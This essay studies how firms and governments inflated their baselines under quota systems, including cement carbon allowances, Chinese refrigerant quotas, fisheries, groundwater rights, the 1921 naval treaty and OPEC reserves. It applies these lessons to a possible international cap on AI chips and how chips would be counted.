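Many companies did something like this in 2012, the year that determined their allowances for 2013. Branger and colleagues estimate that 42 plants in the countries where demand had collapsed should have lost allowances, but only 20 did. Clinker output was 21% higher in Spain and 42% higher in Greece than it would have been without the thresholds. In countries with stronger demand, the rule made almost no difference because most plants were already well above the thresholds.

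Some companies moved production between their own plants. One company in Portugal had three plants, which ran at 34%, 55% and 71% of their historical levels in 2011, measured by emissions, and at 64%, 51% and 60% in 2012. The shift put all three above the threshold. Companies also exported surplus clinker. Net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.6 million tonnes in 2011 to 5.9 million in 2012, much of it to Africa and Latin America. Others used more clinker in their cement in place of cheaper materials such as slag.

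The estimated size of the effect depends on a model of what plants would have produced otherwise. Branger and colleagues refined their analysis and raised their estimate of excess clinker from 5.8 to 6.4 million tonnes, or 5% of EU output, in the version of the study published in 2015. Evidence beyond the model also supports the case for deliberate manipulation. In the low-demand countries, plants clustered around the thresholds in 2012, and company executives consistently confirmed in interviews that they were adjusting output to reach them.

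The cement companies are therefore good evidence that firms will make things they don't need in order to protect a quota. But they had idle kilns, and the thresholds meant that a small increase in output could bring many more allowances. In the example, 80,000 tonnes of extra CO2 brought the plant about 360,000 allowances. If allowances had simply followed output, the same increase would have brought about 72,000, fewer than the plant needed to cover the extra emissions. A chip agreement would create a similar temptation if, say, it gave a much larger quota to any country with more than a million chips, and countries just below a million would need the closest monitoring.

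### What later rules changed

The second phase tightened the caps but kept much of the old allocation method. The approved plans set the total 6.5% below verified 2005 emissions, according to the European Commission's 2008 assessment. Governments could now auction up to 10% of their allowances, and by early 2007 nine planned to auction some, mostly well below the limit. Several began using benchmarks for power stations, but most plants in other industries still received free allowances based on their past emissions.

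Then the 2008 financial crisis and recession cut industrial output, and a surplus returned even though the allowance totals were now based on verified data. In *Losing the lead?* (2012), the campaign group Sandbag calculated that weaker growth would reduce demand for allowances by 2.2 billion tonnes up to 2020. It blamed another 900 million surplus allowances on over-allocation to industry. If Sandbag was right, the recession contributed more than twice as much to the surplus as over-allocation did.

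The common benchmarks introduced in the third phase dealt with some of the original problems. Sartor, Lecourt and Palliere (2013) found that the benchmarks would greatly reduce free allowances compared with the second phase, reward plants with lower emissions and narrow the differences between countries. Governments lost most of their power to favour local factories, and plants no longer gained from having polluted heavily in the past.

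Basing allowances on fixed historical output also had a drawback, as the cement industry showed. Without the thresholds, cement plants would have received 144.5 million allowances based on their 2012 activity, nearly 50% more than if allowances had followed current output. The thresholds were meant to correct this, but because companies worked around them, they reduced the industry's free allocation by only 4%, according to the published estimate. Adjusting allowances smoothly with output would have reduced it by 32%. But companies would then earn allowances for every tonne they produced, so they would have less reason to make less of a polluting product.

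Companies have also kept arguing over what the EU should measure. When cement makers received allowances for clinker, they gained no allowances by replacing it with cleaner materials. From January 2026, the EU bases their free allowances on a broader category of binders and charges importers for the carbon in their goods. Cement Europe's *EU ETS*, an industry position paper, calls the new category unclear and says the changes make it hard to plan investments.

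## What happened when quotas followed past production, catch or pumping?

Unlike most factories in Europe's carbon market, Chinese makers of refrigerant gases had plenty of time to raise their baselines. They learned in 2016 that a treaty would base China's limits on its output from 2020 to 2022. They built new plants, ran them throughout that period, and ended up selling one of their main gases for at least a fifth less than it cost to make. Fishing fleets and Californian water users have also been able to raise the baselines for their later rights, but it is harder to tell how much they did.

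### Refrigerants and the years 2020 to 2022

Refrigerants are the fluids that carry heat out of refrigerators, rooms and cars. Manufacturers adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to replace hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer. HFCs don't damage it, but they warm the climate. A tonne of R125, one of the three main HFCs, causes as much warming over a century as 3,500 tonnes of CO2. In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed in Kigali to limit HFCs too.

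The Kigali Amendment gives each country its own baseline. For rich countries the baseline years were 2011 to 2013, which had already passed. For China and most other developing countries they were 2020 to 2022. India, Pakistan, Iraq and a few others got 2024 to 2026, so their baseline period closes this month. China's formula is

baseline = average yearly HFCs in 2020–2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline,

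with everything converted to tonnes of CO2. Tang, Zhang and Xing (2024), in *Refrigerants*, a Chinese broker's report, give the timetable: China may not exceed its baseline from 2024, and must be 10% below it in 2029 and 80% below it in 2045. No other country's output enters the formula, so this is a proportional freeze with γ at one, plus a fixed bonus.

China then applied nearly the same rule to its companies. The environment ministry's 2023 draft of the 2024 quota plan set each company's quota for each gas at its average verified output in the three baseline years, so an extra tonne produced in one of those years raised the company's annual quota by a third of a tonne. The companies could not have known the exact formula in 2020, but China had run quotas for HCFCs since 2013, and the industry expected the new ones to be based on sales.

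China's largest HFC maker, Juhua, also raised its sales to get more quota. It sold 46% more HFCs to outside customers in 2020 than in 2019, at prices 32% lower, and its profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. A Juhua manager told the paper that the company had sacrificed profit and would end up with the most quota however the government divided it. Juhua had 26% of China's capacity to make R32, the gas in most new Chinese home air conditioners, but its main subsidiary alone received 35% of the R32 quota.

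Companies began building plants well before the baseline years. In 2019 they added capacity for another 80,000 tonnes of R32 a year, 60,000 of R125 and 30,000 of R134a, which is used mainly in cars. Some sped up construction to have plants ready for the baseline years, according to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). Tang and colleagues calculate that R32 capacity grew by 62% between 2018 and 2022, to 510,000 tonnes a year. Output in 2022 was only 255,000 tonnes. About half of the R125 and R134a capacity was idle too.

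By the end, companies were selling R32 for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne, though it typically cost them 18,000 to make. At a loss of 5,000 yuan a tonne, a company would have lost 15,000 yuan over three years to gain a quota of one extra tonne a year. In February 2024, just after the quotas took effect, R32 sold for 21,000 to 25,000 yuan a tonne, according to a broker's note by Yang and Zhang (2024). If the cost was still 18,000, the extra tonne earned 3,000 to 7,000 yuan a year, enough to recover the loss in two to five years. CHEAA, a Chinese appliance-industry site, reports that prices kept rising through 2024 and 2025, so the extra quota probably earned more than it cost.

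### How much of the rush was for quota?

The best evidence of motive is what companies did when the baseline period ended. Yonghe told Securities Times in early 2023 that it had stopped making R32 a month or two earlier, because its past output would already earn it about enough quota. Another maker, Sanmei, said sales in 2023 would no longer affect anyone's quota, so there was no reason to sell at a loss. China's HFC exports fell from 388,000 tonnes in 2022 to 343,000 in 2023.

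China's environment ministry agreed with this account. In a note explaining the draft plan, it wrote that producers had kept supplies ample during the baseline years to raise their quotas. To avoid adding to the glut, the ministry did not hand out all of the part of China's 2024 limit that came from the HCFC bonus.

But the race for quota does not fully explain the price changes. Wang and Wang (2023), a report on the end of the baseline period, points out that prices began to fall sharply in 2019, before the count started. The American trade commission, USITC, found the same fall in import prices for Chinese R125, which averaged $5,494 per short ton in 2018, $3,114 in 2019 and $2,074 in 2020. New plants opening early would lower prices, but several importers told the commission that the threat of American tariffs had done so. The price then rose to $3,533 in the first half of 2021, in the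 middle of the baseline period. Weak car and property markets also hurt demand, according to *Juhua* (2022), another broker's report.

Some of the new capacity would have been useful anyway, because China needed more HFCs each year to replace HCFCs. From January 2022 the government also limited the rush by barring new plants for five HFCs, though IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs* notes an exception for projects that had already passed environmental assessment. But tariffs and weak car sales can't explain why companies shut plants just as the count ended, so the rush was clearly real. Nobody seems to have measured how many tonnes it added.

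China's loose limit does not provide that measurement either. Its HFC consumption in 2023 was equivalent to 769 million tonnes of CO2, according to Climate Control News' *HFC emissions still rising*, against a baseline of 905 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* warns that this leaves room for emissions to grow. But much of that room comes from the bonus for HCFCs. Companies' 2024 quotas for domestic use, multiplied by the warming effect of each gas, total about 570 million tonnes. The remaining 330 million or so of the baseline must be mostly bonus, and it is more than twice the gap between the baseline and actual consumption.

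### The earlier baseline for HCFCs

China's refrigerant makers had faced a similar baseline before. In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs and set developing countries' baselines at their average production and consumption in 2009 and 2010. These countries would freeze both at that level in 2013 and cut them by 10% in 2015. Makers had 15 months before the first baseline year, and each extra tonne they produced in either year could add about half a tonne to their annual quota.

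Gaming is much harder to find in this case. Tang and colleagues say demand was high in the baseline years because the government subsidised appliances for rural households nationwide from early 2009. Some makers of R22, the main HCFC, also earned carbon credits for destroying a by-product, which gave them another reason to keep production high. The R22 market was strong in 2010 and 2011, whereas a rush to produce for quota should have pushed prices down, as it later did for HFCs. Restrictions on mining fluorspar, a raw material, and a shortage of another ingredient helped keep R22 expensive. Prices therefore show no sign of a rush, though those shortages could have hidden a modest one.

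The payoff was also slow. R22 prices stayed low from 2012 to 2016, even after the freeze began, partly because illegal plants were selling R22 outside the quota system and air-conditioner makers were switching to substitutes. Prices then rose strongly in 2017 and 2018, so by the time the HFC count began, refrigerant makers had recently seen how much a quota could be worth. A 2020 article in China Chemical Reporter treats a price rise under quotas as the established pattern.

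### Europe's stockpile earned no quota

The European Union also limited HFCs. It passed the law in April 2014 and based existing companies' quotas on their sales from 2009 to 2012, which they could no longer change. Importers still rushed to bring in HFCs before the limits took effect in January 2015. They imported 122,781 tonnes in 2014, almost double the 2013 amount, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU*.

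The European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015) reports that sales of HFCs on the EU market rose by 61% and gives stockpiling as the most probable reason. EFCTC (2016), which represents European fluorocarbon makers, also suspected large stockpiles but thought they might not account for the whole increase. Some of it may have come from better reporting, since the new law covered more importers of bulk gas. But imports of these gases fell by about 40% in 2015, according to Agence Europe's *Phasing out of F-gases continues in EU, says EEA*, which better reporting would not explain.

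The importers gained a stockpile rather than quota. The limit covered only gas that companies put on the market from 2015 onwards, so companies could later use gas sold by the end of 2014 on top of the permitted amount. The International Institute of Refrigeration reports that people in the industry credited the stockpile with keeping prices lower than experts had predicted. The American AI Diffusion Rule similarly left out chips imported before its deadline.

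Even after the 40% fall, imports in 2015 were about 14% higher than in 2013, which is odd given how much gas was already in storage. One possible reason is that the EU planned to recalculate quotas for 2018 from sales in 2015 onwards, so a company that left its 2015 quota unused would have lowered its future share.

### Fishing for the record

To stop overfishing, fisheries managers often set a total catch and give each boat or company a fixed percentage of it, usually based on past catches. Beder objects that this gives the largest quotas to those who caught the most and fished least sustainably. A skipper who expects quotas also has a reason to make trips that would otherwise lose money, because each extra tonne adds to the boat's record. If the whole fleet does this, the fish stock may be smaller by the time the quotas begin.

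How much a skipper can gain by catching more before quotas begin depends on the rules already in force. The National Academies' *Sharing the Fish* (1999) describes the American fishery for surf clams and ocean quahogs, the first to adopt transferable quotas under the country's main fisheries law. Managers already limited the total catch and the hours for surf-clam fishing, so a boat had little room to build up its record. When they divided the surf clams in 1990, they based 80% of each boat's share on its catch from 1979 to 1988 and 20% on the boat's size. The portion based on size rewarded owners for equipment they held, whether or not they had caught much with it.

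The north-east Atlantic mackerel dispute resembles a chip negotiation more closely, because the parties were governments. The EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands had been sharing most of the catch under a deal that did not include Iceland. Icelandic boats caught about 4,000 tonnes in 2006, 112,000 in 2008 and 159,000 in 2011, according to the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea. The Faroe Islands left the deal and set themselves a quota of 85,000 tonnes for 2010 and 150,000 for 2011. By then, the countries' separate quotas added up to far more than scientists advised.

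In March 2014, after the Faroese had increased their catch, the EU and Norway accepted a Faroese share of 12.6% of the total, up from about 5% under the old arrangement. Iceland had increased its catch even more but did not get an agreement. Larger catches may have strengthened both countries' bargaining positions, but they did not guarantee an agreement.

Both countries had good reasons to fish more besides building a record. As the mackerel stock grew and the sea warmed, the fish spread north and west, and surveys found over a million tonnes in Icelandic waters in the summer of 2010. The catch was also profitable, and Iceland badly needed exports after its banks collapsed in 2008. The two governments argued for larger shares partly on the grounds that the fish were feeding in their waters. Since they would have caught much of this mackerel anyway, we can't tell from the catch figures how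 much they caught to strengthen their bargaining position.

Icelandic companies had another incentive, because they expected their government to divide the mackerel by past catch. In the first years they turned most of it into fishmeal and oil, which are worth much less than mackerel sold as food. They may have been putting tonnage ahead of value, but few boats were yet equipped to freeze mackerel at sea. The government at first issued annual permits instead of permanent shares. Two companies sued, and in December 2018 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that the state should have followed their catch history. A law passed in 2019 based permanent shares on each boat's ten best years from 2008 to 2018, so even catches turned into fishmeal in 2008 could count toward a quota.

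### California's race to the pumphouse

Landowners in California could traditionally pump as much groundwater as they could use until someone took them to court. In 1937 the city of Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and other users of the Raymond Basin, a body of groundwater near Los Angeles. The trial court found that together they were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year, although the basin could supply only 21,900 without running down. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.)

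In *Pasadena v. Alhambra* (1949), the California Supreme Court upheld a ruling that cut all users' pumping by the same proportion. Under the usual rules, landowners using water on their own land would have come first, followed by cities and water companies that took it elsewhere, in order of seniority. The newest might have had to stop completely. The court reasoned that once a basin was overdrawn, every user was openly taking water that belonged to others. In California, someone who does that for five years can acquire a legal right to continue, called a prescriptive right. Because the users had all done this to one another, lawyers called the doctrine "mutual prescription".

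The court measured each user's right by the largest amount it had pumped continuously for five years, and then scaled all the rights down to fit the safe supply. This is the formula for a fixed-total cap:

quota = 21,900 × own record ÷ everyone's records.

If the records had added up to 29,400 acre-feet, a small user who pumped one more acre-foot a year for five years would have gained a permanent right to about three quarters of an acre-foot a year. A city that conserved water or bought it from elsewhere would have lost part of its share to its neighbours. Users of other overdrawn basins could see this after 1949, and they did not know when someone would sue. Courts and legal scholars called the result a "race to the pumphouse".

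Nobody has cleanly measured how much the race to secure rights increased pumping. In the nearby West Basin, a lawsuit that began in 1945 ended in 1961 with rights to about 64,000 acre-feet a year, roughly twice the natural supply. The parties agreed to this loose limit because they could buy imported water to refill the basin. The high total is consistent with a race, but the population of Los Angeles County also grew from 2.8 million in 1940 to 6 million in 1960, which would have raised demand for water even without the lawsuit. The main reason to think the race was large is therefore the incentive to pump, not the pumping figures.

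California weakened the incentive in stages. In the 1950s it let users in parts of the state keep credit for groundwater they left in place when they switched to imported water. In *Los Angeles v. San Fernando* (1975), the state Supreme Court limited mutual prescription. It held that nobody could gain a prescriptive right against a city or other public body, which protected many of the largest users. It also ruled that the five years began only when a basin was truly in overdraft and its users had notice. Under a 2014 law, pumpers cannot support a prescriptive claim with water they took between the start of 2015 and the adoption of their basin's sustainability plan.

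### From yearly output to chips

| Case | Notice before the count ended | Cost of an extra unit | Annual quota it could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HFCs | 6 years | Loss of 4,000–6,000 yuan per tonne of R32 by the end | A third of a tonne |
| Chinese HCFCs | 3 years | Probably low, since demand was strong | About half a tonne, less after 2015 |
| European HFCs | None | Price of the gas plus storage | None |
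| Mackerel | Open-ended | Little, since the fish sold at a profit | Depended on bargaining or the courts |
| California groundwater | Open-ended | Cost of pumping | About three quarters of an acre-foot in the Raymond Basin example |

The Chinese HFC makers had the longest definite notice and suffered the heaviest losses. They needed all six years, because they spent the first three building plants and the next three producing. They also owned their factories, so they could decide by themselves to expand in order to get a larger quota. An AI company would have to persuade TSMC and the memory makers to expand, and those suppliers would earn no quota for doing so. With the same notice, chip buyers would probably add less to the world's supply of chips than the HFC makers added to the supply of refrigerants.

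Chips would also be easier to accumulate than a record of past output. Juhua had to make three extra tonnes to raise its three-year average by one tonne. It also had to sell the gas, which lowered the price of everything else it sold. A company preparing for a chip count would buy each chip only once and could use it, rent it out or store it.

If negotiators averaged chip holdings over three years instead of counting them on one day, a last-minute purchase would bring much less quota. But a chip bought at the start would count in all three years, so the rush would move to the beginning of the period. Averaging did not favour early production of refrigerants, because a tonne made in 2020 counted as much as a tonne made in 2022.

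Whether a formula counts idle equipment matters even more. China gave its HFC makers no quota for unused capacity. A formula based on capacity would have rewarded the idle half of the R32 plants, and their owners would not have had to make unwanted gas at a loss. A quota based on chips held would also count idle chips, just as the part of the surf-clam formula based on boat size counted boats whether or not they fished.

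Negotiators could avoid rewarding idle chips by basing quotas on how much computation each party had run, but parties could inflate that amount cheaply. If each chip used about 2,000 watts, including the data centre's other equipment, and electricity cost 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, running pointless calculations on a chip for a year would cost about $1,200 in electricity, or 3% of the price of a $40,000 chip. Anyone with idle chips in a working data centre could then run them just to build a record of use, as Californian pumpers could with their pumps after 1949.

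## What happened when limits followed warships or oil reserves?

Battleships and oil reserves, like chips but unlike a year's catch of fish, are there on the day of the count whether or not a country uses them. In 1921 the largest naval powers agreed to limit their battleships in proportion to the fleets they already had. Japan got one more battleship into service just before the count and kept it, but its share stayed the same. In the 1980s the oil exporters' group OPEC discussed dividing production partly by how much oil each member had underground. Six OPEC governments added about 300 billion barrels to their stated reserves, much of it apparently just by changing the reported figure.

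### How the Washington conference counted fleets

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Naval Conference on 12 November 1921. He proposed that the naval powers stop building large warships for ten years and scrap many of those they had. According to EBSCO, his plan would have left the United States and Britain with about 500,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and Japan with 300,000. This 5:5:3 ratio roughly matched the three navies' existing strength.

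Hughes wanted to base the limits on existing strength because the alternative was to argue about what each country needed. Britain had an empire to protect, the United States had two oceans to patrol, and an admiral could justify almost any fleet on such grounds. Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. The American delegation answered that Japan could have a larger share only if its existing fleet justified one.

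The difficulty was what to do about unfinished ships. The United States was building 15 capital ships and had already spent more than $330 million on them. Britain had ordered four but had not started building any. The Americans counted each ship in proportion to how much of it had been built, so a half-built ship of 40,000 tons added 20,000 tons to a country's strength and one that existed only as drawings added nothing. They showed their construction records to the British and Japanese experts. Press reports from the conference said the 5:5:3 ratio was generous to Japan when ships were counted this way.

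### The battleship Mutsu

Hughes's list of ships to scrap included Japan's Mutsu, which he described as launched but unfinished. Japanese newspapers objected that the ship was already in service. The navy had commissioned it on 24 October, 19 days before Hughes spoke.

If the Japanese hurried to finish the Mutsu before the conference, as the usual account says, they can't have gained much time, probably only weeks. The Americans first sounded out the other powers in July 1921, which gave the shipyard a little over three months to speed up the work. The Mutsu took almost 41 months from the start of construction to commissioning, while its sister ship, the Nagato, took 39.

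A few weeks could still matter a great deal because Hughes's plan treated unfinished ships in two ways. For the ratio, they counted in proportion to the work done, so taking the 33,800-ton Mutsu from 90% complete to finished would add only about 3,400 tons to Japan's strength, or 1% of its proposed fleet. But the plan also required each navy to scrap the ships it was still building, so whether Japan could keep any of the Mutsu's 33,800 tons depended on whether the ship was finished.

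The three governments agreed on the ratio before they settled whether Japan could keep the Mutsu. The Australian and New Zealand Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* (1921) reports that Japan had accepted the ratio unconditionally the week before, though Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the delegation, pleaded to keep the ship. On 13 December Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, agreed to let Japan keep it. Balfour insisted that the ratio stay the same and that Japan scrap older ships in exchange.

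They then had to decide what the other two navies would get in return. Hughes first suggested that the United States finish the Colorado and the Washington, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website. Balfour protested that Britain had no comparable ships. In the end the United States finished the Colorado and the West Virginia and gave up two older battleships. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each, and agreed to scrap four old ones when the new ones were ready. The new ships, the Nelson and the Rodney, cost about £7.5 million each. Japan gave up the old battleship Settsu.

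The treaty that the powers signed in February 1922 set limits 5% higher than those Hughes had proposed. Its text appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in Hughes's plan (tons) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Limit in the treaty (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Ships with 16-inch guns under Hughes's plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
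| Ships with 16-inch guns under the treaty | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Keeping the Mutsu raised the three limits by a total of 65,000 tons, nearly twice the ship's weight, but didn't change the ratio between them. Japan kept a ship it had already paid for, but it arguably came out worse. Under Hughes's plan it would have had as many ships with 16-inch guns, the most powerful afloat, as the United States, and one more than Britain. Under the treaty it had fewer than the United States and the same number as Britain.

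1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes a clause banning further fortification of American-claimed islands as Kato's compensation for accepting a lower ratio for Japan. It also says he thought Japan needed good relations with the United States and couldn't afford a naval race. The word "unconditional" in the press report therefore seems a little too strong.

The American ships that never entered service probably gave the United States more bargaining power at the conference than the Mutsu gave Japan. Hughes could offer to scrap a fleet that his rivals expected to face within a few years. Britain could make no equivalent offer because its new ships were still only plans. The treaty also let each navy convert two ships it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers, and the United States converted two of its unfinished battle cruisers.

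### Oil reserves that grew on paper

OPEC began setting production quotas for its members in 1982. Demand for their oil was falling, from 31 million barrels a day to as little as 15.5 million in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979*. Every member wanted a larger share of a shrinking total. In 1986 OPEC studied a permanent quota formula with eight criteria, including reserves, production capacity and past production, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge*.

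A country's reserves are the oil it expects to recover from fields it has already found. The figures below, in billions of barrels, come from the oil geologist Colin Campbell's note *ASPO* (2005). The dates in the last column come from Hussain's *Comment* (2005), an Oil & Gas Journal article by a former OPEC researcher.

| Country | Before | After | Increase | Year (Campbell) | Year (Hussain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
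| Kuwait | 64 | 90 | 41% | 1985 | 1984 |
| Abu Dhabi | 31 | 92 | 197% | 1988 | 1986 (whole UAE) |
| Iran | 49 | 93 | 90% | 1988 | 1986 |
| Iraq | 47 | 100 | 113% | 1988 | 1987 |
| Venezuela | 25 | 56 | 124% | 1988 | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 170 | 258 | 52% | 1990 | 1988 |

Some of the disagreement over dates probably arises because one compiler assigns a figure to the end of a year and another to the following January. The sizes differ too, with Hussain reporting that Iraq added 28 billion barrels, about half of Campbell's figure. But nobody disputes that the jumps were large. Oil & Gas Journal's *Six OPEC Nations Have 70.5% of World's Proven Oil Reserves*, written soon after most of them, put the six countries' combined increase at 308 billion barrels in five years.

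The best evidence that quotas were the motive is how closely the countries' figures match. Kuwait raised its reported reserves again in 1987, to 92 billion barrels. The next year, Abu Dhabi reported exactly 92 billion, Iran 93 billion and Iraq a round 100 billion. Geologists in three countries are unlikely to have reached such similar totals independently. The figures then hardly changed. Kuwait reported 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, while it pumped 7.8 billion, and Iran reported 92.9 billion from 1986 to 1993, while it pumped 8.3 billion. New discoveries and better estimates can replace the oil a country pumps, but they would not match it exactly year after year.

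There is also a good case that the old figures were too low. Private oil companies had drawn them up before governments took over the fields, and probably reported only oil they were about 90% sure of recovering. Campbell and Laherrère's *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998) accuses the six governments of inflating their reserves to raise their quotas, but accepts that some increase was justified because the earlier estimates were so cautious.

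Campbell's own estimates support a larger correction than his argument does. Subtracting the oil already pumped from his estimate of all the oil discovered leaves Abu Dhabi with 46 billion barrels in 2004, Iran with 70 billion and Iraq with 62 billion. All three figures are well above what those countries had reported before the jumps, even though they had pumped oil for another 16 years. In Kuwait, drilling for gas in the 1970s turned up oilfields that an early estimate put at 26 billion barrels, the size of the country's first increase.

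The largest jump may have been the most honestly reported. In January 2019 Saudi Arabia published an audit by the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton, which put the state oil company's reserves at about 263 billion barrels at the end of 2017. That was slightly more than the company had been reporting, although it had pumped roughly 90 billion barrels since 1990. The company had commissioned the audit before selling shares, and auditors depend on their client's data. Still, Campbell thought Saudi Arabia had only 145 billion barrels left in 2004. An overstatement large enough to make his estimate correct would be hard to hide from a competent auditor.

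So the increases were probably part correction and part padding, in proportions that varied by country. Outsiders had almost no way to tell the two apart, because the national oil companies didn't publish figures for individual fields.

It isn't clear that overstating reserves won any OPEC member a larger quota. Hussain and Campbell both write that quotas depended partly on reserves. But MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988) reports that OPEC's attempts at a "scientific" formula had failed because members couldn't agree how much weight to give each factor. A week later OPEC gave Iraq the same quota as Iran, 2.64 million barrels a day. Iraq had just reported slightly larger reserves than Iran, but it had also refused for two years to accept a smaller quota than its wartime enemy, and that refusal seems enough to explain the equal quotas.

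Governments had reason to inflate their reported reserves even if they doubted that the formula would ever be adopted. Unlike a company that buys chips early, a ministry spends nothing when it adds 50 billion barrels to a table, so even a small chance of a reward is enough reason to do it.

### OPEC+ hires auditors

OPEC now coordinates production with Russia and several other countries in a group called OPEC+. Its quotas came to be based on what DeGolyer and MacNaughton's *OPEC+ keeps output increase on hold, approves new quota system* (2025) describes as a patchwork of historical baselines. According to Middle East Online's *OPEC+ agrees to keep oil output unchanged*, countries that had built new capacity, such as the United Arab Emirates, wanted higher quotas, while African members whose capacity had declined resisted cuts. Angola quit OPEC in 2024 over its target. S&P Global reported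 that the UAE got a higher baseline of 3.519 million barrels a day for 2025, but the country left anyway in May 2026.

In November 2025 Opec+ agreed to base quotas for 2027 on each member's production capacity. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) defines this capacity as the most crude oil a country could bring on within 90 days and then sustain for a year, allowing for maintenance. DeGolyer and MacNaughton would assess 19 of the 22 members. A non-US firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, which were under American sanctions. Iran's baseline would be its average output from August to October 2026.

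Each member's quota would then be the same percentage of its assessed capacity, according to Baird Maritime's *Gulf producers set for investment surge under new OPEC+ mechanism*. The group also sets total oil production, so this is the fixed-total formula with capacity in place of chips.

Capacity is easier to check than reserves, because engineers can inspect wells, pipelines and export terminals, and an audit can therefore make exaggeration harder. But basing quotas on capacity also gives countries a reason to build more of it. The assessments include planned drilling and new projects, and members can have their capacity reassessed every year. The Saudi energy minister said that the process rewards those who invest. Reuters' *OPEC+ to Spark Spending Race With New Oil Quota System* (2025) predicted that the new system would set off a wave of investment, especially by low-cost producers in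 the Gulf.

There has been little chance to see whether it does. The United States and Iran have been at war since February 2026, Iran has largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, and many Gulf producers are pumping far less than they could. An analyst quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* pointed out that every country with a shortfall can plausibly call it temporary. Auditors have to judge what a country could produce in normal conditions, and disputes about that are harder to settle than disputes about last month's exports.

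Iraq has objected most strongly to the results. The auditors put its capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, or 5 million in Bloomberg's account, and Iraq reportedly says the true figure is 5.2 million. If quotas were 90% of capacity, an assessment 300,000 barrels a day higher would let Iraq sell about 270,000 more barrels a day. At $63 a barrel, the price when the group approved the system, the extra sales would bring in about $6 billion a year before costs.

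Iraq's demands soon went well beyond the auditors' numbers. On 30 November an Iraqi deputy prime minister asked for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, up from 4.431 million, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026). Iraq's oil minister has also argued from need, saying in Reuters' *Iraq seeks higher OPEC oil production quota* (2026) that the country must develop its infrastructure and deserves special consideration. Hughes had hoped to avoid this kind of argument by counting ships.

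OPEC+ failed to set the new quotas at its meeting on 29 November 2026. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, report that Iraq held up the assessment and that Kazakhstan also thought its figure too low. According to Libnanews' *OPEP+ : l’alliance valide la base de calcul, pas les nouveaux quotas* (2026), members approved the assessment as the basis for future quotas but put off the quotas themselves until June 2027. Members who dispute their figures have until the end of March to take them up with the consultants. The next day, Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026) relayed reports that Iraq might suspend its membership, which its oil ministry denied.

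The auditors therefore narrowed the dispute but didn't end it. Iraq and the consultants reportedly disagree by 4% to 6% about capacity, whereas Campbell and the Saudi government disagreed by more than 100 billion barrels about reserves. An auditor can't make a government accept a number, and a government that can leave can use that option to contest the number even when the evidence is poor.

### Chips in production and chips out of sight

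Negotiators would have plenty of reason to argue over unfinished chips. A chip takes about four months to make, compared with 40 for a battleship, but the industry is growing so fast that a large part of the world's stock is always in production. If deliveries keep growing at their recent rate, the chips in factories at the start of 2027 will amount to about 18 million H100-equivalents, equal to a third of everything sold by then. Most are for American companies, so the United States would want credit for them, as it did for its half-built ships, while China would want to count only finished chips.

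A repeat of the Mutsu deal would also loosen a chip cap much more than it loosened the naval limits. The other two navies received 50,000 tons between them to balance Japan's extra 15,000. If China arrived at the talks with a million extra chips and negotiators preserved the American lead of about seven to one by raising everyone's limit, the United States would be allowed another seven million. The agreement would then permit eight million more chips in total, with no gain for China relative to the United States.

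Exaggerated claims are easier to check for chips than for oilfields because a handful of companies make nearly all chips and keep sales records. Smuggled chips are the exception. China could raise its stated holdings from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 2.9 million, without buying anything, by claiming the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips instead of the middle estimate. That increase of nearly half is about the same size as Saudi Arabia's jump in stated oil reserves. But China would have to admit to having the smuggled chips, and inspectors could ask to see them.

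A treaty could also make false claims expensive by requiring parties to surrender chips, much as the navies had to scrap particular ships. Suppose each party must hand over half the chips it declares and may keep or replace the other half. A country that has 80 chips but declares 100 gets a quota of 50. After handing over 50 real chips, it has 30 left and must buy 20 more to use its full quota. If it had bought those 20 chips before the count and declared all 100 honestly, it would have ended up with the same 50 chips and the same quota. The false claim would therefore save it money only if chip prices fell between the count and the later purchase.

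## What counts as a holding, and who can check it?

Much of the argument over a chip count would be about which country gets credit for chips that everybody agrees exist. For example, an American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent all of it to a Chinese company. The United States can then claim the chips because an American company owns them, Malaysia because they are on its territory, and China because a Chinese company decides what they compute. Anyone who wants a bigger quota will buy chips, build data centres or rent capacity, depending on whether the negotiators count chips by owner, location or user.

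### Owner, host and tenant

In an invented example, this data centre holds 50,000 H100-equivalents. Excluding it, the United States has 800,000, Malaysia 50,000 and China 100,000. The total is one million, and the three governments agree to halve it.

| Who counts the data centre | US quota | Malaysian quota | Chinese quota | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's country | 425,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
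| The host country | 400,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
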